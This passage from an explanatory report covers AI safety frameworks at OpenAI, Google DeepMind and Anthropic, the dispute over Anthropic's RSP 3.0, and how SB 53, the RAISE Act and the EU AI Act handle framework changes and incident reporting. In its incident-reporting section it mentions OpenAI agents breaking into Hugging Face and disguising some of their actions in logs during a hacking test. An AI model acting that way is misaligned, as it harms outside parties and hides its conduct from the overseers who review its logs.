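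The most disputed addition was a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then make the adjustment only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it says so publicly, and if it stays more protective than the other developer. These terms are stricter than Fortune's summary, which said OpenAI could release a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

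These conditions would keep a company from quietly weakening its safeguards, but the least careful company could still lower everyone's standards. Suppose an unguarded model creates a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, and each further release with weak safeguards adds 0.2 percentage points. Each company could argue that its addition is not meaningful, yet ten such releases would add two percentage points.

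OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models, much as Anthropic had left ASL-4 undefined. OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out its response to such capabilities.

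The gap remained in August 2026, when OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. On 18 August, the company said it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing definition, described the safeguards it considered sufficient, and released the model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company was still using the label in November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December.

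OpenAI therefore did not update the framework first, although it had expected to. It is less clear whether it broke the promise to halt. It paused only part of its work on Astra and continued smaller-scale training and evaluations under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards for that work and so no longer had to halt it. A critic could reply that the company wrote the standard and judged itself against it within the same few weeks. If OpenAI had published the standard in 2025, outsiders could have checked Astra's safeguards against it.

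OpenAI has since put new rules in blog posts. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to use by staff, and another before public release. It also describes new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and says that OpenAI now thinks frontier training should take place without live internet access. These are substantial improvements on the practices that failed in July, but OpenAI's current rules are spread across a framework from 2025 and several later posts.

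### Google DeepMind and the scoring of frameworks

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version appeared in September 2025, sets Critical Capability Levels for misuse and for AI that speeds up AI research. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before release. The third version extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list. Google presents its security levels as a minimum for the whole field to adopt, which is similar to the approach Anthropic chose in 2026.

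*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, compares 12 companies' policies using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The policies scored between 8% and 35% of full marks. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

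A combined policy can score well above any single one because companies do well on different criteria. If one company scores 60% and 10% on two criteria and another scores 10% and 60%, each averages 35%, but a policy that combined the stronger part of each would average 60%. Much of the possible improvement would therefore require no new ideas. Almost none of the companies stated the largest chance of harm they would accept, specified the capability level at which they would stop development, or had a systematic way of looking for unknown risks.

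The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company could score higher by making a detailed promise it did not intend to keep than by admitting that it would not keep one. The scores also predate version 3.0 of the RSP, which would probably score worse on stopping development and better on reporting.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's first argument for the rewrite is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Without clearer evidence, Anthropic can add safeguards as a precaution, but it has little chance of persuading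 governments that a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's second argument is that one company cannot meet the higher requirements alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security capable of stopping the most skilled state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that had promised such security would have to stop development for years while others continued. Anthropic thinks less careful developers would then lead the field, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

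Karnofsky adds that the old promises distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop, so it was under strong pressure to find otherwise. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and expected it to grow.

A simple calculation shows when this pressure would matter. Let K be what a pause would cost the company, r the chance that outsiders would expose a false denial, and D the damage to the company if they did. Denying that a model has crossed the threshold pays if:

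K > r × D

Suppose that a pause would cost a company $5 billion, getting caught falsely denying that a pause is required would cost $10 billion, and the chance of getting caught is 20%. The expected cost of a false denial is $2 billion, so a company that cared only about money would lie. Anthropic's solution is to remove the commitment to pause, which lowers the cost of honesty. Outside evaluators could also raise the chance of getting caught. At 60%, a false denial would cost $6 billion on average, so honesty would cost less even with the pause in place. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports independent review as much as dropping the commitment.

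Critics respond that a company has not really made a commitment if it revises the commitment once it becomes constraining. This objection does not depend on Anthropic having acted in bad faith. People outside the company had relied on the RSP as evidence that Anthropic would stop if necessary, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression. He says that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for such policies, and that METR's original proposal allowed for exceptions.

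The history partly supports each side. The RSP changed what Anthropic built. Both Anthropic and Karnofsky credit it with the push for classifiers that resist jailbreaks, which required many teams with other priorities to cooperate. These accounts come from people who ran the policy, but the classifiers exist and outsiders have tested them. Anthropic kept its promise when doing so took a reasonable sacrifice, and dropped the promise to pause before keeping it would have taken a very large one. Critics are concerned about the second kind of case, because a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping requires a large sacrifice.

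In August, OpenAI held back its largest training run while a written policy required it to halt, which is some evidence against the claim that no company would stop for the sake of a framework. Anthropic, with no such rule, later postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. These delays show that leading companies can tolerate pauses of weeks, with or without a formal commitment, but Karnofsky was worried about a pause that could last years.

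Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They considered three choices for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which by its own reasoning would let others take the lead. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would encourage it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred. They had never thought a pause likely, so they believed less was lost than other critics did.

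They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a Risk Report that admits to high risk will attract less attention than a broken promise would. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports. Their suggestions include minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and a requirement that the board approve the most capable models. Neither would depend on what rivals do, and outsiders could check both more easily than a general promise to keep risks low.

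Anthropic's reasoning also supports regulation if acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. Williams and Freund thought in March that Anthropic was not pushing for strong rules as hard as this reasoning implied it should. Its chief executive's proposals in November for audits and mandatory waits partly address this criticism.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now cover how the largest developers revise their frameworks and report incidents. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to apply from January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its voluntary Code of Practice sets out detailed steps that a company can follow to show that it complies with the act.

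| Rules | Revising the framework | Reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Review every year | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess every 12 months; send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

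Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

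SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its contents. A developer can face a penalty for ignoring its own policy. It can still weaken the policy and meet the duty on revisions if it publishes the change within 30 days and gives reasons. If Anthropic's RSP had been the framework California enforces, the law would not have prevented version 3.0, but would have required an explanation, which Anthropic did give.

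A legal duty to keep promises may encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate compliance document and kept their main policy voluntary. They may have done this for convenience, because the laws use their own definitions, but a company's most ambitious promises may then be outside the text that regulators can most easily enforce. However, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, which could cover some claims in the voluntary policies.

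The duty to report incidents depends on narrow definitions. California's categories of critical safety incident mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the duty to report would probably have depended on the deception category. The agents had disguised some of their actions in the logs during a hacking test, and lawyers could argue about whether that test was designed to provoke deception.

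The deadlines also start when a developer discovers an incident, so they can't be used to penalise a company for noticing it too late. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within days of tracing it, which would satisfy a 15-day limit, but the more serious failure was the missed warning in May. Annual reviews and outside audits are better suited to that problem, because a reviewer can ask why an alert never reached the right team.

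### How OpenAI's legal framework handles changes

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU code. Senior safety, security and legal staff can propose changes, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to a board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The company then publishes the changes and its reasons in a changelog within 30 days. It reassesses the whole framework at least every 12 months.

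A second process covers reports on individual models. For models subject to the EU act, OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or further training that changes the model's abilities. It will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip this update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is at least as safe as before, or if a more capable one is due within a month. The last exception avoids work on a report that will soon be out of date, but customers may keep using the older model long after the new one is released.

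The legal framework is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some ways. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also includes harmful manipulation, so the law has restored a subject that OpenAI dropped from its voluntary policy a year earlier. This has had little practical effect so far, because OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not defined risk levels for it, as it has for cyberattacks and weapons.

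In another respect, the legal framework is weaker than the voluntary Preparedness Framework. Its highest level of cyber risk has almost the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework. In the legal framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it does not repeat the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. A regulator enforcing only the legal framework would therefore have had less basis for demanding that OpenAI stop training Astra than someone relying on the Preparedness Framework.

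Enforcement is at an early stage. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the case could show how far a court will examine a developer's safety decisions. Judges may find it easier to decide whether a company followed its published procedures than whether its safeguards were strong enough. The framework version in force on the day of the incident would then be important evidence, so companies need to keep old versions and date every change.
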